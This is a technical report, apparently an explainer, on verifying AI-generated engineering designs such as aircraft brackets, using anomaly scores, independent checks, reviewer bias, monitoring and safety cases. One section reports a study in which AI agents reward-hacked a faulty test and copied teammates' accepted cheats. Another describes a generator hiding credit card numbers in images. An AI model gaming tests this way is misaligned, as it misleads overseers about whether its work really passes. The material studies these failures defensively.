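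A trust region deals with the problem earlier by keeping the optimiser where the surrogate is reliable. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to design a small glider's wing together with its flight path. The surrogate gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. The optimiser may choose only wings for which the confidence is at least 0.6 in every condition the glider meets on its path, so the permitted region changes with the manoeuvre.

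They tried a short landing with and without this rule.

| | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost of the landing (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Surrogate's confidence | 0.97 | close to 0 |
| Typical error compared with the solver | 3.5% | 13%, where the solver worked |

Without the rule, the wing appeared 17% better, but its upper surface crossed its lower surface, so it could not be built. The solver failed at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, so the 13% error was measured only at the few where it worked.

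A trust region depends on the confidence estimate, which can be wrong, and it excludes good designs that happen to be unfamiliar. Fan and colleagues avoid excluding these designs by letting the optimiser search freely and checking the best design it finds. If the design's Mahalanobis distance is greater than that of 60% of the training designs, they run the solver. They accept the design if the surrogate's prediction was within 2.5% of the solver's result and the design is better than the original. Otherwise, they simulate more designs nearby, retrain the surrogate and search again.

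Lei and colleagues use the surrogate's answer only as a starting point for a solver, which corrects it until the equations of airflow balance. This reached the required accuracy within 12 seconds in 96.75% of 16,399 cases. In a separate comparison, it was 5.8 times faster than starting the solver from a uniform flow. The method removes the surrogate's errors but not the solver's own, like those that sank Sleipner A.

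### What the flags are worth

In the first worked example, a method with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% flagged 104 of the 10,000 brackets. If the team's anomaly score has the same detection rate but a false alarm rate of 2%, it flags about 200 safe brackets (0.02 × 9,995) and four of the five dangerous ones. The engineers then have 204 brackets to examine, of which one in 51 is dangerous. If they examined 204 random brackets instead, they would find only 0.1 dangerous ones on average, about one-fortieth as many.

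The numbers will vary from batch to batch. If the score catches each dangerous bracket independently, it has a 33% chance of catching all five. If all five have the same fault, it may well catch all of them or none.

An 80% detection rate at a 2% false alarm rate is also optimistic. Studies usually report the AUC, which averages the detection rate over every false alarm rate, including rates far too high for a team to use. If the scores of safe and dangerous designs follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC converts to a detection rate as follows.

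| AUC | Detection rate at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14% |
| 0.88 | 35% |
| 0.96 | 66% |
| 0.98 | 80% |

With a score of 0.88 on estate cars, the ensemble would therefore catch about a third of them. Zero-Deviation scored above 0.98 on impossible wing sections, but those requests were extreme, and nobody has shown that dangerous brackets are as easy to detect.

### Choosing a threshold

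The simplest way to choose a threshold is by review capacity. If an engineer needs 20 minutes for a first look at a flagged bracket and the team has 40 hours, the team can review 120 brackets. It should review the 120 with the highest scores, which sets the threshold at the 120th-highest score.

This makes good use of the available time but doesn't show whether 40 hours is enough. To find out, the team has to compare the cost of more reviews with the cost of missing a fault. In the invented example below, each review costs 100 dollars and finds the fault if there is one.

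| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Brackets to review | Dangerous brackets found, on average | Cost of each extra one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 52 | 2.5 | $2,100 |
| 2% | 80% | 204 | 4 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,004 | 4.5 | $160,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 5 | $1.8 million |

The last column divides the cost of the additional reviews by the number of additional dangerous brackets found. Raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 10% adds 800 reviews, which cost 80,000 dollars and find half a dangerous bracket on average. The team should keep lowering the threshold as long as a miss would cost more than the figure in the last column. If each bracket is for a different engine and a failure could bring down an aircraft, a miss costs far more than 1.8 million dollars. The team should then review every bracket and use the score only to decide which ones to review first.

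If the company will build only two of the 10,000 brackets, a random missed bracket has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being built, so the expected loss from a miss is 5,000 times smaller. As with random sampling, the team would do better to review the whole shortlist instead.

Whether a threshold is practical also depends on how many designs are tested. Fan and colleagues' threshold would send about 40% of ordinary designs to the solver. That is manageable for them because they test only the best design from each search, but it would flag about 4,000 of the 10,000 brackets.

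The detection rate is the weak point in all these calculations. The team can estimate it by treating each of its 12 known failure classes in turn as unknown. For each class, it chooses the features and the threshold without looking at that class, then measures how many of the class's designs the score flags. If the score flags most designs in nine classes and almost none in the other three, the team should expect to miss some new kinds of failure completely. It should report the results by class, because the most common class has 38 of the 120 faulty designs and would dominate an overall average.

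### Where anomaly scores mislead

Critics of anomaly detection point out that unusual designs are often good. The bracket with root-like arms is one example, and 200 of the 204 flags in the example are false alarms. A flag should therefore lead to an independent analysis or an expert's review, not to automatic rejection. Engineers can save time by grouping flagged brackets with similar shapes, but finding that one bracket in a group is sound does not show that the others are.

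The problem is worse when the generator is meant to produce something new. A novelty check would have flagged almost all the wing sections that Lei and colleagues collected, including the best ones. One remedy is to add new designs to the reference set once engineers have validated them, so that after several branching brackets have been added, the next one is no longer flagged. Another is to compare how designs behave instead of how they look. A branching bracket may still carry its load through the lugs and bolts in the usual way, and an unusual stress pattern would be a better reason for concern than an unusual outline.

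There is no equally good way to detect dangerous designs that look ordinary. For the crash tests in the NVIDIA study, Tangsali and colleagues trained surrogates to predict how a car's structure deforms when the thickness of 33 parts varies by up to 20%, then tested them on seven new designs within the same range. In two of these, the structure sprang back strongly after the impact, and the Gaussian process's errors on those two were 3.5 times as large as on the other five. Its reported uncertainty was practically the same for all seven. With dropout, the errors on the two designs were 1.8 times as large as on the other five, and the reported uncertainty was lower.

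Small changes in thickness had led to a different kind of crash, and neither method detected this. A rib that stops a fraction of a millimetre short of its plate could also go undetected. The team should therefore also analyse a random sample of the brackets that the score did not flag. If any of them is dangerous, the team will know that the score misses that kind of fault.

Density models can rate unfamiliar data as more probable than the kind of data they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), where models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers.

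Part of the explanation is that the most probable point can be far from typical. Suppose 100 independent measurements describe a bracket and each follows a bell curve. The bracket with the average value for every measurement has the highest probability density. But a typical bracket is about 10 standard deviations (√100) from that point, because small differences add up over 100 measurements. An averaged bracket could therefore get an excellent score even though no real bracket looks like it.

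Nalisnick's team then proposed testing for probabilities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Other researchers compared each probability with one from a second model that had learned mainly the background. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, because the ranking of designs by density can change with the choice of numbers used to describe them. For example, replacing each thickness with its logarithm leaves the brackets the same but can change which one has the lowest density.

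Newer methods have a related problem. Tangsali and colleagues warn that a neural network can give an unfamiliar design almost the same features as a familiar one. A Gaussian process that measures distance between those features would then report little or no extra uncertainty. The bracket team can test for this by scoring some absurd inputs, such as a solid block, a bracket without lugs and a bracket for a different engine. If any of them gets an ordinary score, the team needs different features before it can rely on the score to detect subtler faults.

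## Independent checks and expert review

The anomaly score in the worked example flagged 204 of the 10,000 brackets. Four of those are dangerous, and the team still has to work out which. A second opinion can help, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the anomaly score's.

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of dangerous designs. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If the second check misses half of the designs that the first one missed, both miss 5%. Each check misses 10% in either case, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference. The team has to run both checks on the same dangerous designs and count how many get past both.

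Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each have a 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.44 between their misses gives the 5% joint miss rate above. A correlation of 1 gives 10%, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

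### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write several versions and combining the outputs by vote. In calculating the reliability, they assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

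Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Most of the programmers had little work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes.

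In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary.

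Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, which is about 173 without it. Voting worked well against that program's failures but was much less effective against mistakes that several programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three members make.

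*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from one model, that share was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

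### Panels of AI judges

A team might instead ask several language models to review each bracket. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

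k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would provide the equivalent of only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The full panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

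Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims, using signals inside the models instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the signals gave a slightly worse result for mixed pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so each reviewer's accuracy deserves at least as much attention as its family.

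Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

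These models are now old, and none was reviewing engineering drawings. The bracket team can measure the correlation itself by giving its 120 faulty pilot designs to each proposed reviewer, though this test covers only the 12 known failure classes.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that can be used without knowing the correct answers. The team asks each reviewer, in separate sessions, whether "a spanner fits on bolt 3" and whether "a spanner does not fit on bolt 3". A reviewer that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If two reviewers both accept both statements for 6 out of 100 brackets, they share an error on at least 6% of the brackets. The true figure may be higher, because the test misses errors where a reviewer is consistent but wrong, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

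### Choosing a check that works differently

The same reasoning applies to solvers. Running two solvers on the same input file may expose a bug in one of them, but if the file contains a wrong load, both will use it.

| Second check | Fault it could reveal | Fault it would probably miss too |
|---|---|---|
| Another solver, same input file | A bug in the first solver | A wrong load or material |
| A new analysis that another engineer builds from the specification | A wrong load, material or mesh | A load missing from the specification |
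| An AI reviewer from another model family | A slip by the first reviewer | A problem that both models find hard |
| Trial assembly with a plastic copy | No room for a spanner | Weak metal |

The check in the last row differs most from a simulation, so the team should do some trial assemblies, even though testing a plastic copy doesn't measure the real part's strength.

The team must also decide what to do when checks disagree. According to Knight and Leveson, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The bracket team can likewise treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate. Voting makes sense when a machine must act immediately, but an engineer reviewing a drawing has time to find out which check is right.

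In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to find changes in long requirement documents. A missed change could leave a car designed to an old requirement. As a public example, they compared two versions of an automotive standard, each more than 100 pages long. For every section of the new version, a language model had to find the matching sections in the old one.

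The researchers kept every section that any of three models proposed, rather than taking a vote. This raised the share of correct matches found to 79%, but it also kept more wrong matches, so they added a necessary-condition check. Like the force-balance test for brackets, it tests something that should be true of any correct answer. In this case, a proposed match should share more vocabulary with the new section than randomly chosen old sections do. The program discarded matches that failed too many of these comparisons. Of the remaining matches, 87% were correct, and the program lost only a few good ones.

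Even so, the workflow missed at least a fifth of the correct matches. A necessary-condition check can reject a bad answer but can't supply a missing one. Cheng and colleagues present their checks as a way to direct engineers to likely errors.

### A separate AI inspector

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second agent improves generated engineering work. One agent, the Creator, wrote a program that predicts how a material such as rubber or skin resists stretching. Another, the Inspector, read the code and judged whether it obeyed nine physical constraints. One constraint is that rotating the whole material must not change its stored energy. If the Inspector reported a violation, the Creator had to revise the program. The researchers then tested the programs numerically at many deformations to see which ones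 actually obeyed the constraints.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs from the Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector's approvals that were correct | 95% | 60% |
| The same, when the Inspector could run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

Tacke and colleagues conclude that the Inspector makes the system more trustworthy. The evidence is fairly good for Kimi but weaker for Opus. Each percentage should represent about 120 programs (three from each of ten runs on each of four datasets), so the rise from 90% to 95% means about six fewer faulty programs, a difference that could be due to chance.

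Without the numerical tests, 97% of the programs the Opus Inspector rejected were sound, compared with 95% of those it approved, so its verdicts did not separate good programs from bad ones. Revisions may still have improved some programs. Tacke and colleagues regard the false alarms as erring on the safe side, but that is true only if the extra objections also catch more faults.

The Inspector could run the numerical tests only when it was unsure. Opus usually ran one or two of them and sometimes made confident but wrong judgments about the rest. The bracket team should run every numerical check on every design, regardless of the AI inspector's verdict, and use the inspector to look for problems that no check covers.

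For the brackets, the team needs the inspector's detection rate, which it can estimate by planting faults. The share of correct approvals would be as misleading as overall accuracy, because almost every bracket is safe.

### Agreement among several generators

Another approach is to accept a design only if several generators could plausibly have produced it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The user has k generators and assumes at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

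1. Pick a generator at random and let it produce a design.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k generators would produce that design.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the design with that probability.
4. If the design is rejected, try again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three generators and s is 2. If their probabilities of producing a certain bracket are 2, 3 and 4 in a million, the algorithm accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If one generator's probability is 1,000 in a million and the others' are 1 in a million each, the acceptance probability is 1/334, or 0.3%. The algorithm therefore rarely accepts a design that a bad generator is far more likely to produce than the others are.

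Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a dangerous output is at most R times the average for the s safest generators. If the two safest each make one dangerous bracket in 2,000 and R is 4, the limit is one in 500, which is four times the rate of either one alone. The method is valuable when the team suspects that one generator is bad but can't tell which.

In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Across 30 requests, the algorithm never returned such a picture. It returned nothing for 37% of requests when R was 1 and always returned a picture when R was 4. The hidden numbers were invisible to the eye, so inspecting the pictures would not have revealed them.

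The method has two serious limits for engineering. First, it needs the probability of each complete design, which teams that rent a language model usually can't get. Second, the safe generators must be likely to produce some of the same designs, but even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text. If the design is a long drawing program, the algorithm might almost never return anything. It would suit short outputs better, such as a choice among standard bolts.

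Agreement among the generators also does not protect against an omission they share. If all three do not account for spanner clearance, they may give similar probabilities to a bracket with a bolt that a spanner cannot reach.

### Keeping the reviewer away from the designer

AI agents that share a workspace can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

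Catching cheats was not enough to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

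The models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid studied agents that do the work rather than review it, and every task was a programming problem. Still, it takes little effort to start the reviewer as a fresh agent with the specification and the finished design, and to keep it out of the designer's conversation. The team should also keep rejected tricks out of any record the designing agents can read.

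### What an expert reviewer needs

An engineer who reviews a flagged bracket needs the original specification, a 3D file to rotate and measure, and the neighbouring parts. Without those parts, for example, nobody can see that a pipe blocks a bolt. The engineer also needs to know which checks the team ran and what each one leaves out.

The order in which the engineer sees this material matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The bracket reviewer should therefore write down a first judgement before seeing the AI inspector's verdict.

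Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking them is much easier than solving the problem. A picture showing a rib in the space needed for a spanner takes seconds to check, while a page of reasoning about fatigue may sound convincing even if it is wrong.

Few controlled studies seem to have looked at engineers reviewing AI-generated designs, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This suggests that rejecting a design should take no more paperwork than approving one.

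Experts doing their own jobs may be less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The studies of experts on realistic tasks found either much weaker bias or none.

*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) cites studies in which automatically generated tests took less effort than manual ones but found fewer naturally occurring faults than tests by experienced engineers. Reviewers should therefore have time to devise their own tests as well as check the generated ones.

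### Rare faults and tired reviewers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These rates may not apply to design review, because the volunteers were not trained inspectors and reviewing the design of a bracket takes much longer than glancing at a picture.

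The effect is still a concern, because only 2% of the flagged brackets are dangerous. If a reviewer misses 30% of the dangerous ones, the team will find 2.8 of the four on average. Since the score failed to flag a fifth dangerous bracket, the overall detection rate would be 56%, not 80%. Planting 20 faulty brackets among the 204 flagged ones would raise the share of dangerous brackets to about 11% and also let the team measure the reviewer's detection rate.

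A heavy workload can also make people miss failures. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checking when they have a lot to think about. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

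Reviewing 204 brackets at 20 minutes each takes 68 hours. The team could divide them among several engineers and compare how many planted faults each engineer finds early and late in the day. If detection falls in the afternoon, shorter sessions would help more than reminding the engineers to be careful.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Two independent reviews of the same brackets can indicate how many faults remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one engineer finds 8 faults of any kind, a second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second engineer found half of the first one's faults (4 of 8). If that engineer also found half of all the faults, the total is 12:

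total = 8 × 6/4 = 12

Together, the two engineers found 10 different faults (8 + 6 − 4), so about two of the estimated 12 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. If both engineers had found three of the same faults instead of four, the estimated total would be 16, with five unfound.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose each engineer has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. On average, each engineer finds 9 faults, and both find 6.5 of the same faults. The formula gives a total of about 12.5, which would leave about one undiscovered, but eight or nine actually remain. Faults that neither engineer could find don't affect the calculation.

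The estimate can also be too high. If one engineer concentrates on stress and the other on assembly, they will find few of the same faults. Dividing the work this way helps them find more faults but makes the estimate of how many remain less reliable. Two AI reviewers with correlated errors would usually make the estimate too low, so a person and an AI reviewer may be a better pair, provided neither sees the other's findings.

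### Auditing the brackets that nobody flagged

Even perfect reviewers can't find a dangerous bracket that isn't sent to them. The score left 9,796 brackets unflagged, and one of them is dangerous. If the team audits 500 of these at random, it has about a 5% chance of including the dangerous one (500/9,796). For a 50% chance, it would need to audit about 4,900.

A clean audit of 500 brackets therefore can't show that no dangerous ones remain. By the rule of three, it is compatible with up to 0.6% of the unflagged brackets being dangerous, or about 59. But the audit is good at revealing a common fault that the anomaly score can't detect. If 1% of the unflagged brackets had a blocked bolt, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and a trial assembly should expose the fault.

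The team should mix the audited brackets with the flagged ones and not tell reviewers which are which. Otherwise, reviewers may assume that an unflagged bracket is safe and look at it less carefully, which is the error of omission that the audit is meant to catch.

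## Monitoring the generator in use and deciding whether to rely on it

Suppose the company keeps its generator running after the first batch and produces 500 new bracket designs a week. The team measured the failure rates, thresholds and detection rates during the pilot, and these may no longer hold if the generator, the checks or the orders change. The team therefore needs records that would reveal such a change and rules for responding to it.

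### What to log

When a mechanic reports a slack bolt, the team has to find every other bracket that might have the same fault. To do that, it needs to have stored the following for each design:

- the generator's version, settings and random seed and, for an agent, its instructions and intermediate designs
- the full specification
- the solver's version and input file, including the loads and the mesh
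- the result of every check, the surrogate's predictions and the anomaly score
- each reviewer's first judgement, final decision and reasons
- later results from assembly, load tests and service

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a similar record for each unit of engineering work, such as drawing the geometry. The record keeps the requirement ("the mechanic can reach the bolts") separate from the rule that a program checks (there must be an empty cylinder above each hole). If a mechanic can't reach a bolt on a bracket that passed the check, the team can then tell whether the program checked the rule incorrectly or the rule was wrong.

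A version number may not be enough to detect changes in a rented language model service, because the provider can change the software around the model without renaming it. The team can check for such changes by running the same 20 specifications every week and comparing the results with earlier ones.

### A control chart

A control chart plots a count over time and shows when it has moved further than chance would explain. If the anomaly score normally flags 2% of designs, the team should expect about 10 flags in 500 designs. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. Control charts usually set the limit three standard deviations above the average, which is 19.4 here, so the team should investigate if 20 or more designs are flagged.

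| True share flagged | Average flags per week | Chance of 20 or more | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 10 | 0.3% | 6 years |
| 3% | 15 | 12% | 8 weeks |
| 4% | 20 | 53% | 2 weeks |

The chart detects a doubling quickly but could take two months to detect a rise to 3%. Adding up four weeks at a time helps detect the smaller rise. The normal four-week total is 40, the limit is 59, and at 3% the total would reach the limit a little more than half the time.

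The score that triggers a flag has to stay fixed. If the team always flags the 10 highest scores each week, the count will be 10 whatever happens to the generator. Too few flags should also prompt an investigation. A week with no flags would occur by chance about once in 24,000 weeks, so a broken scoring program is a much more likely explanation.

This chart can't show whether dangerous designs are becoming more common. At the rate in the first batch, one dangerous bracket appears every four weeks on average. If that rate doubled, the average number of flags would rise only from 10 to about 10.2. The team therefore has to watch other signals too.

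| Signal | A possible reason for a change |
|---|---|
| Failures in each known class | A model update, or different orders |
| A failure in a new class | A missing check |
| Share of designs flagged | Orders unlike the reference designs |
| Gap between surrogate and solver | An optimiser working outside the surrogate's range |
| Reviewers overruling the AI inspector | A worse inspector or, if overrides fall, reviewers who have stopped looking |
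| Failed tests and field reports | An effect that the simulations leave out |

The team should investigate a new class of failure as soon as one case appears. The other signals will unavoidably produce a few false alarms. With 15 charts that each have a 0.3% chance of a false alarm in a normal week, the team should expect two or three a year.

### After a model update or a new kind of order

Tan distinguishes checks that examine each design directly from statistical estimates of how often a generator fails. A sound geometry check works on any bracket, regardless of who or what designed it, but the team has to redo a statistical estimate after any material change to the generator or the orders.

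| Evidence | After a model update | After a new kind of order, such as titanium brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry check for spanner clearance | Still valid | Valid if the new bolts need the same space |
| Detection rate for planted faults | Repeat with faults that the new model makes | Repeat with the new designs |
| Failure rate and estimate of unseen failures | Run a new pilot | Run a pilot of the new orders |
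| Anomaly threshold and surrogate intervals | Recalibrate | Recalibrate with new validated designs |
| Service record of a bracket already in use | Still valid for that bracket | Little use for the new ones |

Aviation already has a similar rule for software tools in the DO-330 standard. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes it, a company can reuse a tool without qualifying it again only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment all stay the same. If the tool changes, the company must analyse and show which of the old evidence still holds.

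Renewing the statistical evidence for a bracket generator would take about eight months of computing on one processor core, because showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean results at two hours each. A team whose provider releases a new model every few months might never finish before the next release. It could stay on an old version for as long as the provider offers it, or rely more on direct checks.

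A new kind of order can be harder to notice than an update, because nobody announces it. For machine-learning systems that encounter unfamiliar situations, the National Academies recommend an "outer loop" in which engineers detect what is new, identify it, and extend the system with new data. Their report is mainly about machines that sense their surroundings, but the bracket team could apply the idea by giving each incoming specification an anomaly score and sending unfamiliar ones to engineers. The National Academies also warn that nobody can fully validate a novelty detector before use, because that would require knowing what the novelties will be like.

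### Why evidence from use comes late

A fatigue crack grows a little each time a part takes a load. If a bracket design cracks after 20,000 flights and each aircraft makes 2,000 flights a year, the first crack appears after ten years. By then the generator has produced another 260,000 designs. Corrosion can take just as long to appear. A large fleet doesn't shorten the wait, because a thousand brackets that have each flown for one year add up to 1,000 years of service but provide no evidence about the tenth year.

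Field results also reveal little about the generator, because the company builds few of the generator's designs. If 40 generated designs are in service without trouble, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the share that are dangerous. That limit doesn't apply to the generator's other designs, because engineers chose those 40 and examined them with extra care.

Prototype tests can speed up fatigue. If each flight loads the bracket 100 times, the crack appears after two million load cycles, which a machine running at ten cycles a second can apply in less than three days. However, the machine applies only the loads that someone has programmed. Corrosion is harder to speed up, because heat and strong salt solution can cause a different kind of damage from that seen in service.

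Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends treating anomalies and near misses as early signs of new kinds of failure, before anyone gets hurt. He points out that some near misses look like successes. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a driverless car, the car's records may show that it kept the required two metres, even though it would have come closer if the pedestrian had stood still.

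For the bracket, the equivalent would be a mechanic filing a corner off a rib to fit the spanner, then tightening the bolt correctly. The maintenance record would show only that the bolt was tight. The team would learn about the problem only by asking mechanics what they had to do to get the bracket on, and by making it easy for them to report such workarounds.

### Learning from recalls

Records of other companies' failures are available immediately. Researchers at Autodesk and the University of California, Berkeley, built the *RECALL-MM* dataset (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) from 6,874 US recalls of consumer products from 2000 to 2024. The recalls affected more than 546 million items. The language model GPT-4o sorted them by type of hazard, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 recalls.

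A designer can type in an idea, such as "a bike suspension made of aluminum alloy", and see the most similar recalled products and why companies recalled them. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025), an Autodesk article by one of the researchers, presents the dataset as a way to make past failures easier to use early in a design.

The researchers also tested whether a language model could predict the hazard from a product's appearance. GPT-4o described a picture of each product, and a model then listed the likely hazards from the description alone. They counted a prediction as correct if the list included the hazard in the recall.

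Accuracy was 73% overall, and above 90% for choking and crashes, but only 49% for safety equipment that doesn't work and 32% for poisoning. The model rarely predicted poisoning for toys, although it was the reason for many toy recalls. Bolanos and colleagues say this is because a toxic substance may not be visible in a picture. Likewise, a picture of a bracket would not show the wrong alloy or a missing coating.

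The 73% is generous because the scoring doesn't penalize extra predictions. A model that listed every hazard for every product would score 100%. The dataset also contains only recalled products, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate for safe ones. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but the scoring problem would remain.

For the bracket team, recalls are more useful as another outside list to compare with its checks. One recall was for a kayak hanger whose buckles released unexpectedly and dropped the load, but aviation reports about loosening fasteners would be more relevant. The comparison would reveal only failures that are new to the team but that others have already reported.

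### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers build one by dividing a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

The bracket team needs to decide whether its main claim is "this bracket is safe on this engine" or "any bracket that passes our process is safe". The first is much easier to support because engineers can test one bracket thoroughly, and it is the only claim the company needs as long as engineers fully analyse every design before building it. The team might divide the second claim as follows.

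| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted bracket can carry the listed loads | Solver results, hand calculations, some load tests | The list may omit a load |
| A mechanic can tighten every bolt | Geometry check, trial assemblies | Some airlines may use other tools |
| The checks catch known faults | Planted faults | The test covers only the faults that someone planted |
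| New kinds of failure are rare | Random full analyses, estimate of the unseen share | The analysis can't recognise every failure |
| Reviewers notice faults that the checks miss | Planted faults among the flagged designs | Real faults may be harder to see |
| The evidence still applies | Logs, control charts, weekly repeat runs | A rare failure could become more common without affecting the charts |

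The last column is the most useful to whoever has to approve the generator. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to attack a safety case as well as defend it, so the team should ask an engineer from outside the project to look for reasons each claim could be false. The team should then reduce the doubts it can and state the rest openly.

Tan also separates evidence into mathematical proof, measured data, recorded decisions by people with authority, and engineering assumptions with some support. Keeping these apart prevents the common mistake of taking a signature to show that a design is correct, when it shows only who accepted it.

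Tan tried his framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, which he divided into 17 units of work. An AI-written drawing program passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses were within the limits, but the mesh tests he had specified beforehand did not show that the stresses had converged. He therefore did not count the stress criteria as passed and referred them to an engineer's judgement. This is a good example of setting the standard of evidence before seeing a welcome result, but it was a single trial by the framework's own author, and Tan does not claim that the spar is safe.

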